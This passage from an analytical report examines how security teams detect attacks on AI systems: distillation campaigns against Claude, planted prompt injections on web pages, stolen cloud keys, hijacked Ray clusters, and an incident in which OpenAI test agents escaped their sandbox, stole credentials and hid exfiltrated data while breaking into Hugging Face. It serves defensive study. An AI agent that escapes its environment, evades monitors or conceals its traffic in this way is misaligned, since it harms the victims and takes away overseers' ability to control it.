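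Pooling evidence across accounts is more effective, provided that the accounts have something in common. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in identical, coordinated patterns. If the 5,380 Moonshot accounts had paid with 100 cards between them, each card would have covered about 54 accounts and 3,000 requests in ten days. Six requests a day from one account is unremarkable, but few customers have a reason to open 54 accounts with one card.

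Similar prompts can also link accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete, transparent reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might write something like it. Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Query-sequence detectors for images also rely on repetition, but reworded prompts are harder to match than nearly identical photographs.

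The ten-day Moonshot operation would have defeated this method as well. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers as the work of its Kimi model. Because the prompts came from real customers, they were as varied as those of any chatbot's users. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The business magazine Inc. Russia adds that DeepSeek did much the same, forwarding over 12.1 million requests in 14 days of July, and that both companies set aside some of the conversations and extracted Claude's reasoning from them. A detector could look for signs of that extraction in the text, but it could detect the forwarding itself only through the accounts, their payments and their network connections.

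### The signs in the US advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI published advice on detecting such campaigns. In the advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), they accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

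Several of the signs also appear in bank and video-streaming fraud, but others make sense only to someone who knows what a distiller wants from a model. The table combines signs from the advisory with those in three summaries of it: Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and an article by CyberInsider. The harmless explanations are examples of what an analyst would have to rule out.

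| Sign | Knowledge needed | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Use out of proportion to the subscription | Fraud | A programmer who runs several coding agents |
| A new account at maximum use at once | Fraud | A company that has moved from another provider |
| Activity day and night without pauses | Fraud | A scheduled program |
| One account on many network addresses | Fraud | An employee who travels or uses a remote-access service |
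| Many accounts with similar registration and payment details | Fraud | A company that buys accounts for its staff |
| Sudden changes in identifying metadata | Fraud | A software update |
| Thousands to millions of questions on one topic | Models | A law firm sorting its archive |
| Requests to write out hidden reasoning | Models | A developer trying to understand a mistake |
| Frequent switching between models | Models | An application that picks the cheapest suitable model |
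| A rapid move to a newly released model | Models | An enthusiastic customer |

A SOC can check the first six signs with sign-in, payment and network records, without reading any prompts. Setting the thresholds takes expertise. Round-the-clock use was a strong sign of automation when people typed their own questions into chatbots, but customers now pay for agents that are supposed to work overnight. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that large companies' legitimate traffic can produce some of the same signals, so volume alone does not establish an attack.

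An analyst needs the prompts, or at least a classifier's summary of them, to use the last four signs, and some idea of which abilities are expensive to develop. A million questions about cooking and a million graded coding tasks may look the same in a billing record, but the coding tasks are much more useful to a competitor. Some cases need more context. According to the agencies, MiniMax used prompt injection to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that it was a MiniMax product. An analyst might mistake that for ordinary branding, since many companies tell a rented model to answer under another name.

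Several signs together are stronger evidence of an attack than any one alone. A new account that reaches its limit on the first day probably belongs to an enthusiastic customer. But if 300 such accounts have similar payment details, send the same kind of reasoning task and switch to a new model on the same evening, a harmless explanation is unlikely.

Distillers have already adapted to some of these checks. SecureWorld describes four tactics from the advisory that the ATLAS catalogue does not yet cover:

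- Companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them. StepFun is said to have organised its access around pools of employees' accounts and spread sessions evenly among them.
- A central system sends each request to whichever model and provider it chooses.
- Software automatically removes identifying metadata from requests.
- The operators treat the choice of route as a pricing problem and look for the cheapest one.

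Automatic removal of metadata could deprive investigators of the kind of evidence that led Anthropic to individual employees in February. Central routing can send requests to the same model directly, through a cloud provider or through a reseller that combines many customers' traffic, so each business sees only part of the campaign, which may look harmless. The agencies therefore want these businesses to share indicators such as addresses, query volumes and timing. SecureWorld points out that the advisory does not specify who would organise this sharing among competitors or what legal protection they would have.

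The agencies' advice on how to respond is more contentious. They suggest that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling the account holder, for instance by reducing the depth of reasoning or sending requests to a weaker model. The secrecy is meant to stop distillers from switching to another route. According to CyberInsider, some distillers already test the quality of answers to detect tampering.

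Silent changes also make false positives harder to find. A customer whose account is wrongly closed will complain, and the provider can correct the mistake, but a customer who receives slightly worse answers may never notice. The provider doesn't hear about these errors, so it underestimates its false-positive rate. The agencies say that providers should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behaviour, but providers can do this only if they recognise who these people are.

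The advisory is better evidence about methods than about particular companies. It does not include the traffic records behind its accusations, and one of its lists cannot be right as written. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek used American models to train R1 and V3. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among those models, but these came out in August and September 2025, several months after DeepSeek released R1. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain this, but the advisory doesn't mention them. SecureWorld also notes that the agencies give no direct evidence for their claim that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

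### What Anthropic changed, and what it measured

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had reduced the data distillers collected from Claude by 90% to 99%. The figure refers to reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while working towards its answer, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three lines of defence, one of which controls where reasoning text can go. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that, with two recent models, API accounts opened since 31 August can no longer edit certain earlier parts of a conversation, and that older models with weaker protections can no longer read reasoning that newer ones produced. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a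 request can use the reasoning from it. These product changes work even if nobody detects the attack.

A two-stage classifier then looks for attempts to extract reasoning. As with the jailbreak filters that Anthropic built earlier, the first stage can afford more mistakes if the second reviews whatever it flags. If the first stage flags a share *f*₁ of harmless requests and the second wrongly confirms a share *f*₂ of those, the overall false-positive rate is:

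*f* = *f*₁ × *f*₂

With invented rates of *f*₁ = 5% and *f*₂ = 2%, the result is 0.1%, the upper limit Anthropic gives for its distillation classifier. Detection rates multiply in the same way. If the stages catch 99% and 95% of the attacks that reach them, the system catches 94%, and the second stage can't catch an attack that the first missed.

In the earlier example of 20 attacks in a million requests, a false-positive rate of 0.1% overwhelmed the SOC with false alarms. Distillation is much more common. Suppose a provider handles a billion exchanges a day, of which 3 million belong to a campaign the size of Alibaba's on its busiest day. A classifier that caught 90% of them, with the same false-positive rate, would correctly flag 2.7 million exchanges and wrongly flag just under a million. Its precision would be about 73%, compared with 2% in the earlier example. An analyst still could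 not read all the flagged exchanges, but could count them by payment card or network and look at the largest groups.

The third line of defence uses bans, usage limits and charges to deter repeated attempts. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, and according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, some bans came less than two hours after a campaign began. Fast bans matter because a distiller keeps every answer it has already collected. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks, including legitimate customers' requests that the classifier flags by mistake. If the 0.1% applies to requests, a developer who sends 2,000 harmless ones a day could have up to two blocked daily and be charged for both.

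The reported drop is large, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from detection. Anthropic introduced the product changes, the classifier and the faster bans close together, and the total does not separate their effects. The measurement also covers only Anthropic's platform, as KultureGeek notes, so some distillers may have moved to other providers. Others may have settled for Claude's ordinary answers, which contain no reasoning tokens but are still useful for training. Anthropic acknowledges it does not know how long the safeguards will remain effective.

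### Replies from China and the accused companies

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American advisory the day after it appeared. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. The ministry describes distillation as a neutral technique used worldwide. In a longer statement reproduced in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, it adds that American companies have themselves reported distilling Chinese models on a large scale. It also objects to the geographic restrictions in American user agreements and argues that the security agencies are protecting private commercial interests.

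The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* reports that none of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment. Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which Anthropic also accused, did not reply. Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions about the October announcement.

The argument that distillation is common practice has some merit. Anthropic agrees that a company can legitimately distill its own models into smaller versions, but US companies have also trained on competitors' output. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company xAI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes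 that American AI companies are defending lawsuits from authors and artists who say the companies trained on their work illegally.

None of this disproves the reports of fraudulent accounts. A provider can object to 5,380 accounts opened under false pretences regardless of its view of distillation. For a SOC, account fraud is also easier to establish than distillation, because it happened on systems whose logs the provider holds.

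How the buyer used all those answers is less certain. After American officials accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distillation, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and some drew attention to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). A provider can tell from its logs that someone collected millions of answers, but not how much those answers improved another company's model, which also depends on that company's engineers, other data and computing power. In an essay first published by Lawfare, Sokhansanj urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models.

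### Planted instructions on public web pages

People who copy a model by training another on its outputs have to send requests to the provider, which can keep a record of them. People who hide instructions in a web page may never contact the company whose agent reads it, so researchers can search the web for these instructions instead.

In a study Google published in April 2026, its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for known patterns of prompt injection. According to SecurityWeek, they then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives.

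Many of the planted instructions Google found were fairly innocent. Some site owners had hidden jokes for AI assistants, while others wanted to keep agents away, give them helpful guidance or improve a page's search ranking. Other instructions were malicious. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's description of pages with instructions for an assistant to delete every file on its user's computer. Google thought such a simple command was unlikely to succeed. Most of the people planting instructions seemed to be individuals running experiments or playing pranks, and they had not adopted the more advanced techniques in recent research.

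The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That is an average of nearly 10% a month, which would triple the category in a year if it continued, but a three-month change is a weak basis for such a forecast. The category's size also matters, because an increase from 50 pages to 66 could easily be chance, while one from 5,000 to 6,600 could not.

Google's method probably finds crude attacks more often than careful ones. A search for known patterns misses new wording, and the later review could not add pages the search had missed. Common Crawl does not contain private emails or shared documents, where attackers can target a particular company. A website can also show one version of a page to an archive and another to an AI agent. The study is therefore good evidence that people plant malicious instructions on the open web, but weak evidence that the skilled attacks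 seen in the laboratory are rare.

It also counts planted instructions without showing how many attacks succeeded. Thousands of agents may have read a page with instructions to delete files, or none may have, and Common Crawl has no record of what any agent did next. To find out, someone would have to match the page's address with the tool records of companies whose agents visited it. A SOC can do this on a small scale by searching its own traces for the addresses that researchers publish.

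### Honeypots that imitate model servers

A honeypot is a decoy system that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. This largely removes the base-rate problem, because almost every visitor is either an attacker or a researcher scanning the internet.

In January 2026 the security company GreyNoise reported on honeypots that imitated servers running Ollama, a program that lets people run language models on their own machines. In one campaign, operators using two network addresses tried dozens of models with simple questions, such as how many states the United States has. GreyNoise thought the operators were probably looking for badly configured proxy servers that would give them access to paid models.

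The same address requested a suspicious number of different models, much as a thief with a stolen AWS key might list the models the key can access. A prompt-injection detector would not have flagged those questions, but a company can watch for this pattern on its own model servers with an ordinary rule that counts model names per address. It can also block addresses that have visited a honeypot.

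Honeypots mostly attract people who scan large parts of the internet for any open server. An attacker who wants one company's customer list has no reason to visit a decoy elsewhere, and a careful attacker may recognise the decoy and leave. The number of visits to a honeypot is also weak evidence of how many real servers attackers have found or what they did there.

### Attacks nobody noticed

Counts of observed attacks can rise because there are more attacks or because defenders have become better at finding them. In February, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to three companies. In September, it attributed more than nine times as many to Alibaba alone, all from three months of the summer. Distillation may have grown that quickly, but Anthropic had also built new tools for linking accounts, and some of the traffic it attributed in September might have gone unnoticed a year earlier.

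Some copying never appears in the provider's logs under the copier's name. Anthropic accuses another Chinese company, SenseTime, of using Claude transcripts bought from data vendors, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). The provider might catch the vendor, but the buyer has no account to ban and can reuse the transcripts.

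Two providers that shared their findings could make a rough estimate of what both had missed. Biologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake: they catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one provider finds *n*₁ campaigns, another finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

With 20 campaigns on one list, 15 on the other and 10 on both, the estimated total is 30. The providers have found 25 different campaigns between them, so about five remain unnoticed.

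The formula assumes that every campaign targets both providers and that one provider finding a campaign doesn't make the other more likely to find it. Neither assumption is quite true. Large, careless campaigns are easy for both providers to find, so the two lists will overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate will be too low. In the extreme case, both providers find only the same 20 noisy campaigns, and the formula gives a total of 20 however many quiet ones there are.

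## What incident reports show about detection

A count of campaigns can suggest how common an attack is, but an incident report can show how a particular intrusion was detected. Victims and security vendors have published detailed accounts of a few attacks on AI systems. The useful details in each are what the intruders attacked, what the first sign was, which log recorded it, how long detection took, and whether anyone needed to understand machine learning to detect the attack. Most of the accounts are clear about the first three but vague about how long detection took.

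### Stolen cloud keys

The word LLMjacking comes from Sysdig, whose researchers described a case in 2024. Intruders broke into a server that ran a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and took cloud keys from it. Their script could check keys for ten AI services, including AWS Bedrock and OpenAI. It tested Bedrock keys with the deliberately broken requests described earlier, which set a maximum answer length of −1.

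The intruders also checked whether invocation logging was on in Bedrock. They seem to have planned to resell access through a program called OAI Reverse Proxy, which pools stolen keys behind one address. According to its documentation, the program doesn't use AWS keys that have logging enabled, for "privacy" reasons. Turning on invocation logging may therefore deter some thieves as well as record what others do.

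The first sign was a failed model call in CloudTrail that asked for an answer of −1 tokens. A working application has no reason to do that, so an analyst could find the call odd without knowing anything about machine learning. Sysdig doesn't report how long detection took. Its researchers had switched on both destinations for invocation logs to collect as much data about the attack as possible, which suggests that they were watching an account set up for this purpose. A detection time from such an account would be a poor guide to how quickly an ordinary company would notice the attack.

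The report's best-known figure is a cost of over $46,000 a day. Nobody received such a bill. Sysdig calculated what a thief could spend on Claude 2 by using the full quota in four AWS regions around the clock:

(500,000 tokens per minute / 1,000) × $0.016 × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080

The price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens is the average of the input and output prices. A thief who used 5% of the quota would cost the victim about $2,300 a day, which a company with a large cloud bill might not notice for weeks. Heavier use is easier to spot because it adds more to the bill and, if it exhausts the quota, blocks the victim's own applications. The first person to notice could then be a developer whose chatbot has stopped answering.

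Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that attackers made a few hundred Bedrock requests on a typical day, but 61,000 in three hours on 11 July, or about 340 a minute. That burst was about 72% of the 85,000 requests Sysdig detected. Someone who checked spending each morning would have found it only after it was over. An alert threshold set above a few hundred requests a day would have caught the burst but missed the theft on most other days.

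The attackers also changed their methods quickly. Some deleted the invocation-logging settings instead of giving up on a key, which left only the CloudTrail entries. Others switched to the Converse operation within 30 days of its release. The rule in Sysdig's first report would have missed these calls because it matched only InvokeModel, and CloudTrail records Converse calls under their own name.

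Sysdig could read the prompts of thieves who had not checked for logging. About 95% of the prompts involved role play. One user appeared to be a student at a Russian university who wanted help with a project about chatbots. A company that uses its model to sort invoices would recognise within minutes that prompts like these were not its own. But the sample excludes thieves who checked the settings first and left, so the typical thief may be more careful than the ones Sysdig observed.

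Wiz's *New Developments in LLM Hijacking Activity* describes a second case with usable dates, a campaign that the cloud-security vendor calls JINX-2401. Wiz's staff were searching clients' logs for known LLMjacking techniques and for signs of intruders who had visited the company's honeypot. They found a user account that was calling Bedrock from a commercial VPN and failing every time. They then looked for the same behaviour elsewhere and found an account with administrator permissions in another client's cloud. The intruder there had created several new users, each named with one capital letter, five lowercase letters and three digits. The model calls still failed because the client's organisation-wide rules blocked them.

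The earliest activity Wiz lists began at 11:52 UTC on 25 November 2024, and Wiz dates its discovery to 26 November. If the list is complete, detection took between about 12 and 36 hours. This is fast, but Wiz was already hunting for this kind of attack, and it mentions no alarm raised by either client.

All the evidence was in the control-plane log, and understanding it required no knowledge of models. But the activity in the first 45 minutes came from 21 neighbouring network addresses, so a rule that counted failures by address would have divided them among 21 separate counts. Elastic's rule for stolen long-term keys, described earlier, would not have fired, because it requires a successful call. The pattern in the user names makes a good signature, but the intruder could change it by editing one line of a script.

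### Mining on clusters that run anyone's code

The next two campaigns targeted computing power. Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work over a cluster of machines. An engineer sends a job, which can be any program, to the cluster's dashboard, and Ray runs it. The dashboard requires no password by default, because Ray's developers intend it for closed networks, but many owners have connected their dashboards to the internet.

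In March 2024 Oligo Security, a vendor that monitors running software, reported a campaign it named ShadowRay, in which intruders had been sending their own jobs to such clusters to mine cryptocurrency and steal credentials. Some of the machines had been compromised for at least seven months. MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. The end date is the month of Oligo's report, so it probably marks when the attacks were last observed rather than when they stopped.

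In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe a second campaign by different intruders. The two Oligo researchers noticed it in early November 2025 and found signs that it might have begun about 14 months earlier, in September 2024. They had returned to the subject because some of Oligo's customers ran Ray, and they studied the attack largely from outside, through exposed dashboards and the public code repository the intruders used to distribute their software. They don't describe any victim that noticed the intrusion on its own.

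The malicious jobs were hard to tell from real ones, and a rule against any one of their steps would also fire on ordinary work. The intruders sent the jobs through the same interface as the engineers, so there was no stolen password or failed login to detect. The jobs requested a list of machines from Ray and placed a copy of the program on each, which is also how a large training job can start. They downloaded scripts from GitLab, where many companies keep their code. Once the mining program was running, it used the name of a Linux system process or a network filter, and its traffic was encrypted like a visit to a website.

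Ray's job history nonetheless held the evidence. Lumelsky and Elbaz could see in it the commands that opened remote connections to the intruders' servers. The intruders read it too, and used the error messages to fix scripts that had failed. To detect the attack, an analyst mostly needed a list of the jobs the company had meant to run. The analyst didn't need to know how models learn, but did need to be able to ask the machine-learning team whether a job was theirs.

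One of the scripts counted the processors in a cluster and claimed 60% of them, rounded down. Lumelsky and Elbaz think the intruders chose this limit to avoid immediate detection, while Wiz says it was to avoid an obvious loss of performance.

Suppose an alarm goes off when a cluster's average use stays above 90% for 15 minutes. A miner that caps its use at 60% of an otherwise idle cluster will never trigger it. But if the company's own jobs already need half the cluster, total demand exceeds 100%, and either the alarm goes off or somebody complains that training has become slow. The cap therefore hides a miner best on clusters with plenty of spare capacity.

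Whether the cap kept the campaign hidden is less clear. Several of the compromised clusters were running at 99% or 100%. In one with more than a thousand machines, about 60% of the cluster was at full use. If the rest were idle, the average would be 60% and an alarm on the average would not go off, while an alarm on each machine would go off about 600 times. Many companies would have switched off the per-machine alarm, because training jobs are meant to keep machines fully busy. No owner has reported that an alarm failed because of the cap, so the explanation remains the researchers' inference.

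Usage figures can also be wrong. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use while 23.9 GB of GPU memory was occupied, because the mining program ran as a separate process that the dashboard did not count. Readings directly from the GPUs would have shown the discrepancy.

The campaign was otherwise noisy. Infected machines contacted the code repository every 15 minutes. Of the 65 antivirus products on VirusTotal, 28 recognised one of the mining programs. The intruders' scripts also killed competing programs, including some that used more than 25% of a processor, which often ended legitimate work. An engineer whose training run died for no apparent reason may have been the first person to notice the intrusion's effects, and would probably have restarted the run. Standard security software could have caught much of this, so the long delay was more likely because nobody was watching these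 machines.

The mining can also distract analysts from the intruders' access to passwords and data. The intruders took database passwords, and on one server they could reach a 240 GB archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. A remote connection to another victim stayed open for 22 hours. An analyst might close a mining alert as a nuisance once the miner is gone, but anyone able to run a miner on a cluster could also read whatever the cluster's jobs could read.

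### How Hugging Face noticed its intruder

The best-documented case is a break-in at Hugging Face, a model-sharing company. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reports that an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of its production infrastructure. A malicious dataset caused one of the machines that process uploads to run the intruder's code. From there the agents collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

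Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were. They turned out to be OpenAI models taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. The agents had escaped their closed test environment and gone looking for the answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might hold.

Hugging Face noticed the attack through a system that uses a language model to triage security telemetry, where several signals together pointed to a compromise. The model read ordinary security records and was not a detector of attacks on models, so the case is better evidence for using AI in a security operations center than for any method of monitoring prompts. Hugging Face has not published how many false alarms the system raises, so its precision is unknown.

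The detection time has to be inferred from other events. Breached.company, a security blog, reports that the agents first read files on a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, and the security team had cut network access by then, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents therefore had access for up to about 58 hours. Two-thirds of the recorded actions took place on the Saturday and Sunday, according to noze's daily figures.

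Accounts differ on why it took that long. Hugging Face published a fuller history, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze's summary, several security tools produced signals, but nobody connected them during the attack, and the alerts' severity stayed too low. Breached.company writes that the tools did connect the signals and that only the severity was wrong. According to the first disclosure, connecting the signals led to the discovery. This fits Breached.company's account better, though the signals may have been connected late.

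The severity is the same in both versions, and the remedy is consistent with it. Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". The same failure could have happened with a human intruder using a stolen password. The agents differed in their speed, going from running code on one machine to administrator access on several clusters in under 13 hours.

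### Logs the attackers left behind

The first disclosure mentioned tens of thousands of automated actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the later count of about 17,600 recovered actions, which began on 9 July, two days before the agents reached the production machines. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs the agents had left on an outside server they used as a base. Much of the best evidence therefore came from the attackers' records, which a more careful intruder would have deleted.

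Some of the evidence was also unreadable at first because the agents had compressed and scrambled the data they sent out. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. A victim that stopped after the simple search would have left about three-quarters of the stolen credentials in use.

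The agents sent their commands through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, which each compromised machine checked for new instructions every five seconds. The machines normally read datasets, so the destination would not have looked suspicious. The regular checks might have stood out if somebody had measured how often one machine normally rereads the same file.

Hugging Face gave the log of recovered actions to analysis agents based on language models. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

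Hugging Face first tried leading models (Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze) through their providers' commercial services. The requests contained large volumes of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked them. A filter that checks only the text can't distinguish someone who wants an exploit explained to investigate a break-in from someone planning one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. It now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

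The advice is sound, though Hugging Face has an interest in giving it because its business depends on open models. Providers could also solve part of the problem by verifying incident responders in advance. The speed of AI analysis is easier to establish than its accuracy. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent roughly $400,000 over six days investigating the same incident with AI agents. Breached.company reports that they found these agents "often unreliable". Some adopted the point of view of the agents they were meant to examine.

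### Alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI had a chance to detect the same agents earlier, because they attacked its own systems first. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report shows in unusual detail how an attack can continue even when alerts work. The test environment had no direct internet access, but agents could fetch software packages from Artifactory, an internal package store. In May, during training, agents stuck on impossible tasks began to leave each other notes there. An internal team observed this, and some forbidden internet access, late that month.

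Alerts and responses followed over the summer:

- **27 June.** A security tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see what answers. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **5 July.** An alert followed the collapse of the package store under the agents' traffic. This time responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that somebody had gained administrator control. They took the store offline and revoked credentials, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
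- **19 July.** A tool flagged unusual calls to identity services. The investigation that followed led OpenAI to stop the tests and, a day later, to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face.

The alert that ended the tests came 22 days after the first one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

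All three alerts were conventional: a port sweep, an outage and odd identity calls would have looked much the same if a human intruder had caused them. A SOC can detect such events without knowing anything about machine learning, but it needs some of that knowledge to interpret them. During a hacking test, a responder can explain a port sweep as part of the test, because the agents are supposed to hack. To reject that explanation, the responder has to know which targets the test allows and see that agents on separate tasks were not supposed to talk to each other. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the message exchange in early July.

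Detection in July depended partly on luck. Agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the 19 July alert, but that activity had not contributed to the Hugging Face break-in. Nothing in the report suggests that another alert would have revealed the connection if the agents had not attacked those systems.

OpenAI and Hugging Face each had half of the explanation in their logs for nine days after the agents first reached the production machines, and they worked out what had happened only when they compared their findings. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its investigators had found. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the intruder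 had used them. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the network name of OpenAI's package store.

Monitoring the models might have detected the attack sooner. The agents wrote out their plans in their reasoning. According to Breached.company, OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents touched any Hugging Face system. That monitor was not running during these tests. In another experiment, OpenAI replayed some of the agents' runs to a second model that reviews risky actions, and it flagged most of the dangerous ones.

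These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for and gives no false-positive rate. A monitor for a hacking test has to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones in runs that contain many of both. A reasoning monitor also depends on agents writing out their reasoning. According to Breached.company, these agents made little effort to hide theirs because they did not believe anyone was recording it.

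### Why these cases are the ones on record

In these cases, the signs that investigators could use were failed calls, strange jobs and unusual identity activity. None of the cases came to light through a suspicious prompt, a drift alarm or a wrong answer from a model. They don't show that a SOC can protect AI systems with its existing methods, because only attacks that someone noticed get reported.

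The effect can be large. Let *a* be the share of attacks that leave ordinary traces, *r*₁ the chance that such an attack is noticed and published, and *r*₂ the same chance for an attack whose only traces are in a model's inputs and outputs. The share of published reports that describe ordinary traces is then:

*a* *r*₁ / (*a* *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) *r*₂)

With invented values of 15% for *r*₁ and 1.5% for *r*₂, attacks that leave ordinary traces make up 91% of the reports if they are half of all attacks, and 71% if they are only a fifth. A reader who sees mostly stolen keys and hijacked clusters therefore learns little about how many chatbots have obeyed planted instructions or how many models attackers have poisoned.

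The same problem affects detection times. The seven months for ShadowRay is a minimum, and it comes from machines that somebody eventually found. The average leaves out clusters where attackers are still mining cryptocurrency undetected.

Incident reports also reflect who wrote them. Sysdig, Wiz and Oligo all sell detection products, so they have a reason to prefer alarming figures, such as a worst-case daily cost or a count of more than 200,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, which includes honeypots and servers that nobody has attacked. A reporter's access to data probably has a larger effect, because it limits which attacks they can find. A cloud-security company can search many clients' control-plane logs but seldom their prompts, so it finds attacks on accounts. The providers that reported distillation campaigns found them in their own customers' requests, which they could read.

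Vendors' technical evidence is more reliable than their claims about scale. Sysdig and Wiz published log entries, addresses and user names that other companies can search for in their own records. Claims about what a product would have caught deserve more caution. After the Hugging Face incident, Elastic matched each stage of the attack to its existing detection rules, which may help a SOC decide which rules to switch on. But Hugging Face had alerts from several tools during the attack, and none seemed urgent enough on a Saturday, so more alerts of the same severity might not have helped.

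Companies that report their own incidents have interests too. Hugging Face stressed in its first disclosure that it had detected the attack largely with AI, and the low severity of the alerts came out later. OpenAI stresses in its report that the safeguards in its products would have flagged activity that its test environment did not. These two accounts are still the strongest evidence in the group because the companies held separate logs and agree on the main facts. Most victims publish nothing, and some may never learn that they were attacked.

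In the table below, time to detection runs from the earliest known activity against the system until somebody recognised it as an intrusion or stopped it.

| Case | What the intruders attacked | First useful sign | Where the evidence lay | Time to detection | Knowledge of machine learning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMjacking, 2024 | Cloud accounts with access to models | Invalid model calls | Control-plane log | Not published | None |
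| JINX-2401, 2024 | Cloud accounts with access to models | Repeated failed model calls from a VPN | Control-plane log | 12 to 36 hours, by a vendor already hunting | None |
| ShadowRay, 2023–24 | Exposed Ray clusters | Not published | Compromised machines, including their command histories | At least 7 months for some machines | Not clear from the published account |
| ShadowRay 2.0, 2024–25 | Exposed Ray clusters | Malicious jobs on exposed dashboards | Ray's job history | Up to about 14 months | Only which jobs the engineers had planned |
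| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Dataset-processing machines, then internal clusters | Several security signals that a language model had triaged | Security telemetry, then the agents' own logs | At most about 58 hours | None to detect it |
| OpenAI's test environment, summer 2026 | Package store, then internal clusters | Agents' notes and forbidden internet access in May; port sweep on 27 June | Package store, network and identity records | Weeks, despite earlier alerts | Yes, to see that the agents had gone beyond their test |

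## Where security teams and machine-learning engineers work differently

At OpenAI the alerts worked, but the responders did not know enough about the test to see what was wrong. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed security staff and machine-learning engineers about this kind of problem since at least 2020. Most samples are small, and several studies predate the agents companies now run. Researchers often find that people in each profession assume somebody else is protecting the model.

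### What practitioners said about attacks on models

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports the Microsoft survey of 28 organisations that preceded the ATLAS catalogue. At each organisation, the researchers spoke to a developer who built models and to the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. The introduction's figure of 25 organisations without the right security tools seems to include three government bodies that did not answer the question satisfactorily. The results section excludes those three and gives 22 of 25, but the proportion is nearly nine in ten either way.

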